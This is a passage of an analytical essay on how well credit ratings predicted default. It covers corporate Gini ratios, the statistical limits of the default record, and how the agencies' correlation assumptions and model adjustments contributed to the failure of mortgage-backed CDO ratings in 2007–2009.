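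The 2024 counts also show roughly how much the bottom grade, CCC/C, contributes to the Gini ratio. The one-year ratio for that year is 88% if plus and minus signs are ignored. It would have been 69% if S&P had rated all 342 of its CCC/C companies B instead. The difference overstates the effect of late downgrades, because some of these companies had been rated CCC/C for a long time or had started there. But it does show that a high one-year ratio depends heavily on identifying companies already in serious trouble.

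Repeat defaults add to the effect. After a default, including a distressed exchange, S&P treats the company as a new issuer and gives it a new rating, often CCC+ or lower, so a second default is much easier to predict than the first. AMC Entertainment, a US cinema chain, defaulted three times in 2024, each time after S&P had given it a new rating of CCC+. Only the first default counts in the one-year rate for 2024, because the company re-entered the database too late for the other two. But a second default does count when a company defaults in one year, receives a low rating and defaults again the next year.

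Repeat defaulters are now common. S&P put them at 31% of the year's defaults through September 2026. S&P Global Ratings' *All Credit Research* (2026) puts the share through October at 44%, the highest since 2008. October's seven defaults are too few to explain the increase, so the two figures probably use different definitions. Either share is large enough to affect how the one-year results for 2026 should be read.

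The longer-horizon Gini ratios are a fairer test for an investor who buys a bond and keeps it.

| Period after the start date | Average Gini ratio, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 82.9% |
| 3 years | 75.1% |
| 5 years | 71.7% |
| 7 years | 69.2% |

Late downgrades inflate the one-year ratio, but they cannot explain a ratio of 69% over seven years, because that ratio depends on ratings S&P assigned long before most of the defaults. The seven-year ratio was bound to be somewhat lower than the one-year ratio, since a sound company has more time to deteriorate in seven years than in one.

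### How much the record can prove

Adding up the companies that S&P rated at the start of each year from 1981 to 2024 gives about 196,500 company-years. About 81,000 of these were speculative grade, and they produced 2,866 defaults, a rate of 3.54% a year. If every default were independent of the others, the standard error of that average would be:

√(0.0354 × 0.9646 / 81,000) = 0.065 percentage points

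The true long-run rate would then very probably lie between 3.4% and 3.7%, a narrow range for such an uncommon event.

But company defaults cluster, because a recession or a rise in interest rates hurts many borrowers at once. Five bad years (1990, 1991, 2001, 2002 and 2009) contain 9% of the speculative-grade company-years and 24% of the defaults. A more cautious calculation treats each year as a single observation. The yearly default rates have a standard deviation of 2.52 percentage points, so the standard error of an average over 44 years is roughly:

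2.52 / √44 = 0.38 percentage points

The plausible range widens to between 2.8% and 4.3%. About 2,400 independent company-years would give the same precision, so clustering shrinks the effective sample for estimating the level of risk by around 97%. The true reduction is somewhat larger, because bad years tend to come in pairs and so are not independent of each other either.

The evidence for investment-grade companies is thinner still. They had 91 defaults in about 115,600 company-years, and 52 of those came in two episodes, 2000–2002 and 2008–2009, which therefore supply most of the evidence about the level of investment-grade risk. A third episode of similar size would noticeably raise the average default rate, and another quiet decade would lower it.

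Clustering weakens the test of ranking much less. A recession raises default rates in most grades together, so B companies can still be compared with BB companies under the same conditions in the same year. Each year therefore tests the order of the two grades separately, and the order held in 43 of 44 years, which is very strong evidence that the ratings ranked speculative-grade companies correctly.

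The record is weakest as a guide to how high defaults can rise in a bad year, because the reliability of that estimate depends on the number of severe downturns in the data and hardly at all on the number of companies. In 2006, S&P's figures covered 25 full years and tens of thousands of company-years, but only two severe waves of defaults, in 1990–1991 and 2001–2002.

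## How the rating scale was extended to pools of mortgages, 1999–2006

S&P began rating securities backed by pools of loans in 1978 and Moody's in 1983, both on the same letter scale they used for companies. By 2006, the record for US mortgage securities still did not include a severe wave of defaults. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

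MacKenzie used technical documents and interviews with 77 people in the market, 16 of them current or former agency employees, to reconstruct how the agencies rated these securities. Most of those 16 were CDO specialists, so the study is better evidence about CDOs than about the mortgage securities inside them.

### Rating a pool of mortgages

An agency's mortgage group had to judge how many loans in a pool could default before a given tranche lost money. S&P required a AAA tranche to survive default rates like those of the Great Depression. Its analysts started from a benchmark pool of loans to borrowers with good credit, then adjusted the default rate for the loans in the actual pool. In MacKenzie's illustration, if 10% of the benchmark loans would default in a depression, the figure for a pool of subprime loans with small deposits and little proof of income might be 40%. If lenders then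 recovered half of what each defaulting borrower owed, the pool would lose 20% of its value, and the AAA tranche could make up the other 80%. In practice, about four-fifths of a typical subprime security had a AAA rating.

From the mid-1990s, statistical models estimated how much riskier each loan was than the benchmark, using data such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. These models treated defaults as independent. The agencies allowed for default correlation mainly through the depression scenario, which raised the default rate of every loan at once. They also demanded more protection for pools concentrated in one region, so lenders pooled loans from across the country.

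### Rating a CDO built from mortgage securities

In 1999, a team at the broker Prudential Securities issued a CDO whose assets were ABS tranches. MacKenzie believes it was the first of the type that later became common. The team had noticed that some ABS tranches paid more interest than company debt with the same rating. A CDO could collect that interest, pay less to investors in its own highly rated tranches, and leave a profit for the people who arranged it. Issuance passed $20 billion in 2001 and reached $308 billion in 2006.

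Each agency had separate groups for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. At S&P in 2007, about 90 analysts rated mortgage securities and about 85 rated CDOs, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. When a bank wanted a rating for a CDO that held, for example, fifty BBB tranches of mortgage securities, the mortgage group had already rated each tranche by the method above. The CDO group used those letter grades without analysing the loans again.

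The collateralized debt obligation (CDO) group converted each letter rating into a probability of default. In June 2006, S&P's model assigned a BBB-rated asset-backed security a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. The group then added an estimate of how much investors would recover after a default, and a correlation for each pair of tranches in the pool. S&P's model simulated 100,000 outcomes for the pool, and analysts used them to calculate how much protection each layer of the CDO needed.

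The model came from the market for company debt. It was a Gaussian copula model, a type that S&P adopted in November 2001, Fitch in 2003 and Moody's in 2004. In these models, each asset has a value that rises and falls, and the asset defaults if its value drops below a set level. The correlation, normally between 0 and 1, measures how closely the values of two assets move together. A company's value in the model is roughly what the business is worth. The CDO groups treated each tranche of a mortgage security much as if it were a company bond, although the value of a tranche has no such obvious meaning.

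S&P had seen far more defaults by companies than by asset-backed securities (ABS), so it estimated ABS default probabilities by scaling company default rates to fit the limited ABS record. That record showed a lower default rate than the company record, and the agencies increasingly assumed that an ABS was less likely to default than a company bond with the same rating. Years of few ABS defaults therefore lowered the default rates the agencies used to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

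### Diversification counted twice

Diversification reduces the risk particular to each asset, but not the risk from a cause that affects them all. This made the two-step method unsafe, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a bank pools 5,000 mortgages from across the country. In ordinary conditions, each has a 5% chance of default because of illness, divorce or some other household misfortune. About 250 borrowers will default, and the total will seldom fall outside 220 to 280. Assume again that a loan in default returns nothing. A BBB tranche that absorbs losses between 10% and 15% of the pool starts to lose money only after 500 defaults, so such defaults alone are very unlikely to cause it a loss. But suppose there is also a 2% chance of a national fall in house prices, which would make 1,000 borrowers default and wipe out the tranche. The tranche then has a 2% chance of default, almost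 all of it due to house prices.

A CDO buys 50 such tranches from 50 similar pools, and its senior layer loses money if more than 15 of them fail. All 50 will fail if house prices fall across the country, and none will fail otherwise. The senior layer therefore has the same 2% chance of loss as a single BBB tranche. Buying 50 tranches instead of one does not lower that chance, because the mortgage pools had already removed the risk that diversification can remove.

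A BBB rating does not show how strongly a tranche's losses are correlated with those of other tranches, so the CDO model had to assume a correlation. If it treated the fifty tranches as independent, it would put the chance of a loss on the senior layer at less than 1 in 100 trillion. With a correlation of 0.3, it would give about 0.2%, which still makes the senior layer look ten times safer than the tranches backing it. The correlation would have to be around 0.8 for the estimate to reach about 2%, the same as for the individual tranches.

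A rating agency's mortgage group gave credit for the spread of loans within each pool, and its CDO group then gave credit for the spread of tranches across pools. MacKenzie describes this as eating the free lunch of diversification twice. The second step would have been reasonable for company bonds, because much of the risk of a single company's bond comes from that company's own products and managers, and no earlier pooling has removed it.

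An agency could have avoided the error by using the mortgage group's method throughout. S&P's standard for AAA was survival in a depression, and BBB tranches did not have enough protection to meet it. Most of them would stop paying in a depression, so a CDO that owned little else would stop paying too, and its largest layers could not deserve AAA. MacKenzie reaches much the same conclusion, but notes that a full analysis would have meant merging the loan records of many pools and following the cash through every layer. Even after the crisis, people in the market regarded that as not fully practicable. CDO managers could also usually replace assets, and the analysis would have had to be redone after each change. These are good reasons for not doing the full calculation on every CDO, but weaker reasons for never checking the result against the agency's own definition of AAA, which would have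 taken very little computation.

The agencies did look through to the underlying debts when they rated CDOs made from tranches of other corporate CDOs. The CDO group was responsible for both levels. It merged the companies behind all the smaller CDOs into one pool and ran the model on that pool, so it counted diversification only once. It also identified companies whose debts appeared in several of the smaller CDOs, where a single default would have damaged all of those CDOs. The stricter analysis made these products less profitable to arrange, and their market stayed small.

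MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labour within the agencies, and not only the pursuit of fees, affected the ratings. This is fairly persuasive, since the agencies earned fees from both products. But looking through to a list of companies is far easier than looking through to the 250,000 mortgages in the example above, so the agencies may have chosen the thorough method where it took less work.

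### Where the correlation of 0.3 came from

Under S&P's older method for rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), if one industry made up more than 8% of a CDO's pool, S&P lowered the rating of every debt in that industry before doing its calculations. When S&P switched to a new model in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry, partly because this produced ratings similar to those from the older method. It then used the same 0.3 for two asset-backed securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, and 0.1 for two from different sectors.

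MacKenzie's sources disagree about how far S&P had tested the ABS figure. A 2004 paper by S&P's Frank Parisi suggests that the agency estimated its ABS correlations statistically. One interviewee recalled that S&P had tried to, but had too few defaults to get a stable answer, and that it chose 0.3 partly for consistency with the company figure. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that he remembered correlations of 30 out of 100 for companies and 40 out of 100 for mortgage securities, and said that the second should have been 80 or 90. The ABS figures of 0.3 and 40 out of 100 may refer to different versions of the model.

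Modellers could check a correlation between companies by seeing how closely their share prices moved together, looking for clusters of past defaults, or working backwards from the market prices of standardised CDO tranches. None of these methods worked well for mortgage securities, because they had no share prices, very few had defaulted, and a comparable market in standard tranches opened only in February 2007.

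The missing market may have mattered more than it seems, because market prices had already exposed a weakness in the model for company debt. A pool should have one correlation, whichever tranche an investor buys, but modellers had to enter a higher figure for the safest tranche than for the middle ones to match market prices. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) found that four of the five company-debt modellers who had discussed the model's merits with them before the crisis were critical of it. Hardly anyone raised the same questions about mortgage CDOs, which people in the market thought were dull.

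Defaults were scarce, so Moody's estimated correlations from changes in ratings, which were more common. It started with a correlation of 0.22 between two subprime securities and added 0.1 if both came from the same year. This was a sensible use of the available data, but ratings had changed little in a calm period, and every change was Moody's own decision, so the estimate partly reflected the agency's habits. Fitch relied on expert judgement and apparently used a correlation of 0.55 for subprime securities. But its model worked through the years one at a time, which tended to produce fewer large clusters of defaults, so its ratings may have been no stricter. Fitch's share of CDO ratings fell from about 65% before 2004 to about 15% in 2006–2007, so it was S&P's and Moody's figures that shaped the market.

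S&P's assumed correlation of 0.3 looked cautious in 2001, which suggests that S&P did not choose a low number to win business. Losses on pairs of US mortgage pools in 1995–2002 had an average correlation of only 0.06. The CDOs of the time were also more varied than later ones. Subprime mortgage securities typically made up 30–40% of the pool, alongside securities backed by credit card debts, car loans and aircraft leases.

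By 2004, three-quarters or more of the pool was commonly subprime, and the reasons for leaving the correlation assumption unchanged had become harder to defend. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to arrange, so a large and growing business depended on the lower figure. Gary Witt, a managing director in Moody's CDO group, had become uncomfortable with how little correlation the agency's method assumed. He told the Senate subcommittee that work on improving it had to be done at night and at weekends because rating new deals filled the working week. In June 2005, Moody's adopted part of his proposal. Even Witt did not think at the time that the ratings were wrong, but he did think Moody's was putting too few resources into getting them right.

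### The informal estimate of 0.8

In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies modelled the underlying mortgages directly, out of what one of them called intellectual curiosity. They applied the simplest Gaussian copula model to pools of individual loans and found that a correlation between loans of 0.3 to 0.4 best fitted the ratings their agency usually gave to mortgage securities. They then simulated losses across many pools, recorded when each BBB tranche defaulted, and found that the correlation between the tranches was about 0.8.

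Tranches are more correlated than the loans behind them for the same reason as in the invented example. Much of the risk in each mortgage is separate, so two mortgages are only moderately correlated. Pooling thousands of them cancels most of the separate risk and leaves the shared risk, so tranches of different pools move almost together.

The specialists did nothing with the result. Another group rated mortgage CDOs, and the specialists considered their own method simplistic and never wrote it up. The evidence is thin because it consists of an anonymous recollection MacKenzie gathered, with no document to check it against. But it is more useful than Gugliada's figure of 80 or 90, which came with hindsight, because the specialists worked from their agency's existing ratings and needed no data from the crisis, so other analysts could have made the same calculation. Goldman Sachs began modelling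 mortgage CDOs in a broadly similar way at about the same time, and its results also seem to have been much more pessimistic than those from the agencies' method. MacKenzie could not establish whether these results influenced the bank's decision in late 2006 to sell or hedge its mortgage holdings.

The effect of using 0.8 instead of 0.3 depended on what the CDO owned. The table compares two invented pools, each with subprime securities and five other sectors of equal size. It uses S&P's correlations of 0.3 within a sector and 0.1 between sectors, then raises only the correlation within subprime to 0.8.

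| Subprime share of the pool | Pairs in which both securities are subprime | Average correlation, subprime at 0.3 | Average correlation, subprime at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in about 2001 | 12% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 75%, as in about 2004 | 56% | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The wrong figure for subprime hardly changes the average in the earlier pool, but it understates the correlation by more than half in the later one. S&P's number could therefore have been nearly harmless when the agency chose it and dangerous three years later, even if no one changed the model.

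### The default record in 2007

On 26 September 2007, eleven weeks after the first mass downgrades, S&P's head of ratings, Vickie Tillman, defended the agency before the Senate Banking Committee. *Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman* (2007) gave the share of US residential mortgage securities rated by S&P that had defaulted by 15 September.

| Original rating | AAA | AA | A | BBB | BB | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
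| Share that had defaulted | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 1.09% | 2.11% | 3.34% |

The grades are in perfect order of default rate, and the rates themselves look excellent. Tillman pointed out that they were lower than the long-term rates for similarly rated company bonds, in some cases by a wide margin. The Senate subcommittee later quoted the AAA and BBB figures as evidence that highly rated investments had historically been safe. In *Testimony of Deven Sharma*, another S&P executive said that the agency's published studies had repeatedly confirmed the quality of its ratings, including those of structured securities, while conceding that its assumptions about mortgage securities from late 2005 to mid-2007 "did not work".

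The figures were a poor measure of risk, though there is no sign that they were false. They combined all securities issued since the late 1970s, and the market had grown so quickly that a large share of them were new. Altman had identified the same problem in the high-yield bond market almost twenty years earlier. A table by year of issue and age would have avoided it.

Defaults are also a late sign of trouble in a mortgage security, because borrowers first have to stop paying, lenders have to foreclose and sell the houses, and the losses have to use up the layers below the security. Tillman told the senators that S&P had needed to downgrade some mortgage securities before their pools had suffered substantial losses. S&P's analysts therefore expected trouble that its default statistics could not yet show.

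The most serious limitation was that the period included no large national fall in house prices, which the United States had not had since the Great Depression. The closest test was the recession of the early 2000s, when the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments doubled in six months and stayed high for two years. Most investors lost nothing, even in BBB tranches. But house prices kept rising throughout, so owners who could not pay could often sell the house and repay the loan, and lenders that did foreclose recovered more of their money. The episode showed only that the securities could withstand missed payments while prices rose, but investors concluded much more from it. In February 2001, Moody's remarked that "we often hear that no ABS security has ever defaulted", which was not quite accurate even then.

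The loan data behind the ratings also came mostly from a housing boom. A Deutsche Bank presentation from February 2007, quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, noted that the performance data for subprime loans dated mostly from the mid-1990s onwards. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. A former Moody's managing director compared rating mortgage pools from this data to forecasting the weather in Hawaii from a century of observations in Antarctica.

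Some of S&P's researchers expected defaults to rise from their low level because of lower-rated deals and riskier products such as interest-only mortgages, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Upturn in Volume of Low-Rated MBS Deals Could Alter Historically Low Default*. The buyers had also changed. Investors in BBB tranches had once commonly examined individual loan records, and could insist that the seller remove bad loans before they would buy. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB subprime tranches, and their managers would have lost their fees if they had refused them all. MacKenzie considers it plausible, though unproven, that losing the sceptical buyers made reckless lending easier. If so, the earlier good record was partly due to the checks of investors who had since left the market.

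S&P set the protection for AAA tranches at a level meant to withstand a depression. The default record provided almost no evidence of whether that level was high enough, because there was no depression between 1978 and 2006 and the default rate would have been close to zero even if the protection had been far too small.

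## The failure of mortgage securities, 2007–2009

### Downgrades and losses

Market prices for mortgage securities fell before the default statistics showed much trouble. On 15 June 2007, the investment bank Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of mortgage CDOs from two failing hedge funds at a rival, Bear Stearns. According to MacKenzie, Merrill Lynch could sell them only at about 20% of face value. Moody's began its mass downgrades less than four weeks after the seizure.

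Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted the downgrades of structured securities in Moody's database: 986 in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first three quarters of 2008. The average downgrade also grew, from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, and 31% of the downgrades in 2008 were of securities rated AAA. By contrast, in 2002, the worst year for company bonds in the data, Moody's downgraded 30% of them, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. One would expect a weakening borrower to be downgraded by one or two notches, so downgrades of five or six suggest that many of the original ratings were too high, which is how Benmelech and Dlugosz interpret them.

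By February 2009, banks and insurers worldwide had written down $520 billion, of which $218 billion came from CDOs built from asset-backed securities. Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Banks had so much of this debt because they often kept the safest layers of the CDOs they assembled, as those layers paid too little interest to attract outside investors.

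### Assumed and realised default rates

MacKenzie compares the default probabilities in S&P's CDO model, as of June 2006, with what happened to US subprime mortgage securities issued in 2005–2007.

| Original rating | Assumed to default within three years | Had defaulted by July 2009 | Realised rate as a multiple of the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 13 |
| AA+ | 0.014% | 1.68% | 120 |
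| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| AA- | 0.053% | 12.03% | 227 |
| A+ | 0.061% | 20.96% | 344 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| A- | 0.118% | 36.65% | 311 |
| BBB+ | 0.340% | 48.73% | 143 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB- | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The periods do not match exactly. By July 2009, securities from January 2005 had four and a half years to default, while those from December 2007 had only about a year and a half. This difference matters little when the gaps are this large.

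The securities' default rate still rose with every step down the rating scale. But the BBB securities defaulted more often than companies rated CCC/C, whose long-run average five-year default rate is 46.53%, according to S&P.

By July 2009, only one in a thousand of the AAA mortgage securities had defaulted, although S&P and Moody's had downgraded many of them. It was still early to judge how many would eventually default. That month, S&P raised its projected losses on subprime loans from 25% to 32% for those made in 2006, and from 31% to 40% for those made in 2007, according to FloorDaily's *S&P Revises Mortgage Loss Estimates Higher* (2009). S&P expected the change to hurt securities originally rated AAA. Even so, the top tranches held up far better than any below them.

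### CDOs built from the lower tranches

CDOs that had bought the lower tranches failed in large numbers. The usual measure of failure is an event of default, which typically occurs when the value of a CDO's pool drops below the face value of its top layers, which were originally rated AAA. Investors in the safest layer then take control and can take all the remaining income or sell the assets. MacKenzie gives these figures for CDOs of asset-backed securities, as of 2009.

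| Date of issue | Share with an event of default |
|---|---|
| 2005 | about 30% |
| First half of 2006 | over 40% |
| Second half of 2006 | over 70% |
| 2007 | over 80% |

*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 of these CDOs, originally worth $641 billion, and estimated that write-downs would eventually total $420 billion, or 65%. About 71% of those write-downs had happened by March 2011, so the total depends only partly on projections. The estimated loss was 44% for CDOs issued in 2004 and 84% for those issued in 2007. Estimated losses averaged 55% for senior AAA layers, 80% for junior AAA layers, and more than 90% for every grade below AAA.

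The AAA layers of these CDOs had about as much protection as the AAA tranches of mortgage securities. In CDOs of BBB tranches, layers making up 25% of the pool absorbed losses before the junior AAA layer, compared with 23% for the AAA tranches of a subprime security. But losses of about 8% on the underlying mortgages were enough to wipe out the BBB tranches, which left the CDO with nothing. Forecasters in early 2007 mostly expected subprime losses of 3–5%, so losses about twice as high as expected could make the CDO worthless without touching the AAA tranches of the mortgage securities.

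How many AAA CDO tranches defaulted depends heavily on how default is defined. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, followed the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs of all kinds until July 2009. Measured by value, 3.9% had fallen to D, the grade for debt in default. Another 31.2% had fallen to CC, a grade for debt close to default, and 36.9% were still AAA. The share is therefore 3.9% if only debt in default counts, and 35.1% if debt close to default is included.

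In early 2009 S&P put the default rate of AAA structured securities since 1978 at only 0.5%. The economist John Quiggin (2009), in *Standard & Poors strike back*, replied that CDOs were, as far as he knew, the largest group of these securities and that most of them were only a few years old. His objection is a good one and applies equally to S&P's figures for September 2007.

### Correlation and the level of default risk

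The best-known explanation for the failure is that the agencies assumed too little correlation between defaults, and the contents of the CDOs support it. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 533 CDOs issued in 2005–2007. On average, 70% of the pool was securities backed by home loans, and another 19% was tranches of other CDOs, which were mostly exposed to housing too. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

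Different CDOs also depended on the same securities. A CDO could take on the risk of a bond without owning it by selling a credit default swap, a contract that pays the buyer if the bond defaults. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime tranches appeared 36,901 times in the 727 CDOs. These tranches were worth $64 billion but accounted for $140 billion of CDO assets. Because the same tranches appeared repeatedly, a single default could damage many CDOs.

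A trading group at Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion because it underestimated the correlation between defaults on US mortgage securities. The group correctly expected many BBB tranches to default and had bet $2 billion against them. Between September 2006 and January 2007, it also took on the risk of the safest CDO layers, apparently confident that too few BBB tranches would default together for losses to reach those layers.

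Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) used simulations in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* and attributed part of the mispricing of CDOs to badly specified models and a shortage of data, since the assets in the pools had a short history.

But correlation alone cannot explain the mortgage securities' default rates, because it affects how defaults cluster, not how many there are on average. If S&P was right that an average of 0.061% of A+ securities would default within three years, then whatever the correlation, a three-year period in which 20.96% default can occur at most once in 344 such periods, or about once in 1,000 years, even if there are no defaults in the other 343. Yet the United States had already had a housing collapse of similar severity in the 1930s.

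A rough calculation separates the two errors. Suppose that a collapse like this happens once every 75 years, about the gap between the Great Depression and 2007. That is one three-year period in 25. If no securities default in the other 24, the average default rates are:

| Original rating | Realised rate ÷ 25 | S&P's assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.004% | 0.008% |
| A+ | 0.84% | 0.061% |
| BBB | 2.2% | 0.488% |

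On this estimate, S&P's assumed rate was 14 times too low for A+ securities and nearly five times too low for BBB ones. The remaining factor of 25 in the gap arose because the securities of 2005–2007 coincided with the one bad period. The AAA rate was not too low, at least based on defaults up to July 2009. Two collapses are too few to establish how often they happen, but even if the true interval were 150 years, the assumed A+ rate would have been seven times too low.

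In 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime tranches were at risk of downgrades if growth in house prices merely slowed to 5%. Cordell and colleagues point out that the tranches were therefore at risk even without a fall in prices. An agency could have learned this by testing one security at a time, without estimating correlation.

The crisis itself caused some of the defaults. As MacKenzie describes, falling prices forced banks to record large losses, which may have helped to shut down subprime lending and then reduce credit generally. Borrowers could no longer refinance, and unemployment rose. To forecast the default rates of 2009 correctly, an agency would have had to foresee damage that its own ratings would help to cause. This partly excuses the agencies, but not for their ratings of the BBB tranches, which were vulnerable to conditions much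 milder than a crisis.

### Weaker loans and declining standards

Lending standards had fallen before the crash. MacKenzie cites three studies, each using a different method, that found lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans. By the end of 2009, 15.6% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure, and borrowers were behind on payments for another 25.3%. Unemployment and falling house prices also contributed, and MacKenzie considers the relative importance of the three causes unsettled.

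Weaker loans need not produce bad ratings, because an agency can demand more protection for a riskier pool. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2009), in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, tested whether the agencies had done so. They collected 3,144 deals from 2001–2007, backed by about 12 million subprime and Alt-A loans. Alt-A loans fell between prime and subprime and often required little proof of income. For each half-year, they built a simple statistical model of mortgage default from data that was already public. They then compared each new deal's predicted default rate with the share of the deal that stood below AAA.

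The protection below AAA in subprime deals rose between 2001 and 2004 and then stayed roughly flat, while predicted risk kept increasing. Ashcraft and colleagues estimate that risk-adjusted protection fell by about 13 percentage points for subprime deals and by 3 points for Alt-A deals between early 2005 and mid-2007. Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of this decline, because it raised the risk of default and the agencies did not respond. Changes in the loans themselves account for the rest.

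Michael Kanef, who ran Moody's structured finance group, gave the Senate a different account. He testified that between 2003 and 2006 the agency had raised its loss expectations and the protection it required by about 30%, and that it had repeatedly warned about lending standards. The 30% figure may well be accurate, but the adjusted estimate implies that risk rose by more than that, which would make the increase too small.

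MacKenzie doubts that declining rating standards could have been the main cause. Apparently using another version of the same study, MacKenzie reports that the share of a typical subprime deal rated below AAA fell from about 24% to 19%. That change is modest compared with default rates up to 344 times the assumed level. The estimate of 13 points is more than twice this 5-point fall, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it. CDOs issued in 2004, before standards began to decline, were still projected to lose 44%, although some of their managers may have added newer securities later.

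The ratings contained useful information, since deals that were riskier at the outset had more protection. But the simple model's predicted default rate matched the later performance of deals more closely than the protection below AAA and below BBB did together. Deals with many low-documentation loans, for which the lender had not fully checked the borrower's income, did worse than their ratings implied. The agencies also had little history with some of the new products. Interest-only loans, for example, grew from 0.4% of the loans in Alt-A deals in 2001 to 62.3% in 2007.

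### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the results of the rating agency's own model. The agency, which they do not name, was one of the three main ones. On average, 63.4% of a CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA, 12.1 percentage points more.

Agencies openly say that a committee can depart from the model, so an adjustment can be legitimate. The best predictor of the adjustments, by far, was the model's own result. The agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4% in the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the least AAA, and made almost no change in the fifth where the model allowed the most. Features that might justify a better rating than the assets alone, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments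 were also more likely to be downgraded by July 2009, the opposite of what one would expect if analysts had known of strengths that the model left out.

The same data showed that the agency had also departed from its published limits on the default probability for each grade. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA CDO tranches met only the AA limit. From about April 2007, new CDOs mostly met the AAA limit, but the agency continued to judge older ones by the looser standard. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. The looser limit added only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, much less than the adjustments did. They estimate that without the looser limit or the adjustments, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

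The rating agency's adjustments to its model's results cannot have been the main reason that mortgage CDOs failed. They enlarged the AAA share by an average of 8.1 percentage points in CDOs of asset-backed securities and 16.0 points in CDOs of company loans, yet by mid-2009 the agency had downgraded 79% of the AAA tranches in the first group and only 30% in the second. Without the adjustments, the protection below AAA in the average CDO of asset-backed securities would have been about 28% instead of 20%. The average asset in these pools was rated A-, and 36.65% of A- subprime securities from 2005–2007 defaulted. If investors recovered little from the defaulted securities, losses on a pool of such securities would have exceeded 28% too.

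### Rating shopping and fees

An issuer that can choose between agencies may choose the most lenient, which is called rating shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of it in 30,499 securities that CDOs had bought. They compared securities with one, two and three ratings, since an issuer might have used only one agency because the others were stricter.

| Number of agencies | Share downgraded by January 2008 |
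|---|---|
| One | 12.8% |
| Two | 16.2% |
| Three | 21.8% |

These raw figures are the opposite of what the theory predicts. But most of the securities with a single rating dated from 2004 and 2005, before lenders made the worst loans, and they were more often ordinary mortgage securities than CDOs. After adjusting for the year and type of security, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and 13.8 points more likely among AAA securities. Securities that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded.

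The result is plausible but depends on the statistical adjustment, and the data end before most of the downgrades. It also concerns only about 6% of the securities, since most had two or three ratings. Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between the three largest groups of AAA CDO tranches: those rated by all three agencies, by Moody's and S&P, and by S&P and Fitch. The 23 tranches that only S&P rated did better than the rest, but that is too few to mean much.

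Ratings shopping could have done harm even if results were similar across agencies. An issuer could threaten to leave without doing so, and if every agency relaxed its standards in response, their ratings would still agree. Benmelech and Dlugosz raise this possibility themselves. Of the securities that both S&P and Fitch rated, 81% received the same rating from each, and that agreement could equally well reflect similar models or shared pressure.

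Observers disagreed about how much the issuer-pay model contributed to the failure. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's executive, told Congress that the model's conflicts of interest deserved much of the blame, because banks could play the agencies off against each other. Deven Sharma of S&P replied that virtually nobody had expected such a steep fall in the housing market, and that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails by 2008, but those made public at first were mainly a few embarrassing ones, including one in which an analyst worried that the agency's model captured less than half of a deal's risk. MacKenzie concluded from a larger set, released by the Senate subcommittee in April 2010, that there had been both pressure over market share and some internal doubt about ratings.

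MacKenzie nevertheless puts more weight on the agencies' division of labour, and says it is very hard to measure how much deliberate misconduct contributed. Ashcraft and colleagues note that ratings were most generous when the volume of new deals was highest, and so were the fees at stake. This timing fits the theory that an agency will risk its reputation when current profits are large enough, but it also fits honest overconfidence at the top of a boom.

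The direction of the errors is better evidence. Honest mistakes should sometimes make ratings too strict, but 84% of the adjustments Griffin and Tang measured were upwards. Shared optimism about house prices might explain this for mortgage CDOs, but the adjustments were largest for CDOs of company loans. The evidence suggests that the agencies corrected errors that lost them business more readily than errors that brought it in, though it does not prove that anyone knowingly sold a false rating.

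### What a better scoring system could have caught

A score based on rank order, such as the Gini ratio, would not have shown the failure at all, because as of July 2009 the higher-rated subprime securities of 2005–2007 had still performed better than the lower-rated ones.

The decline in standards was the easiest part of the failure to detect, because evidence about the loans arrived long before any tranche defaulted. Each pool contained thousands of mortgages, and some borrowers miss payments within months. If the agencies had published an expected default rate for every pool, outsiders could have scored those forecasts separately for each year of issue and compared them with a simple public model. Early defaults rose between 2005 and mid-2007, so the scores would probably have shown by 2006 that the agencies were falling behind, although they would not have shown how bad things could get.

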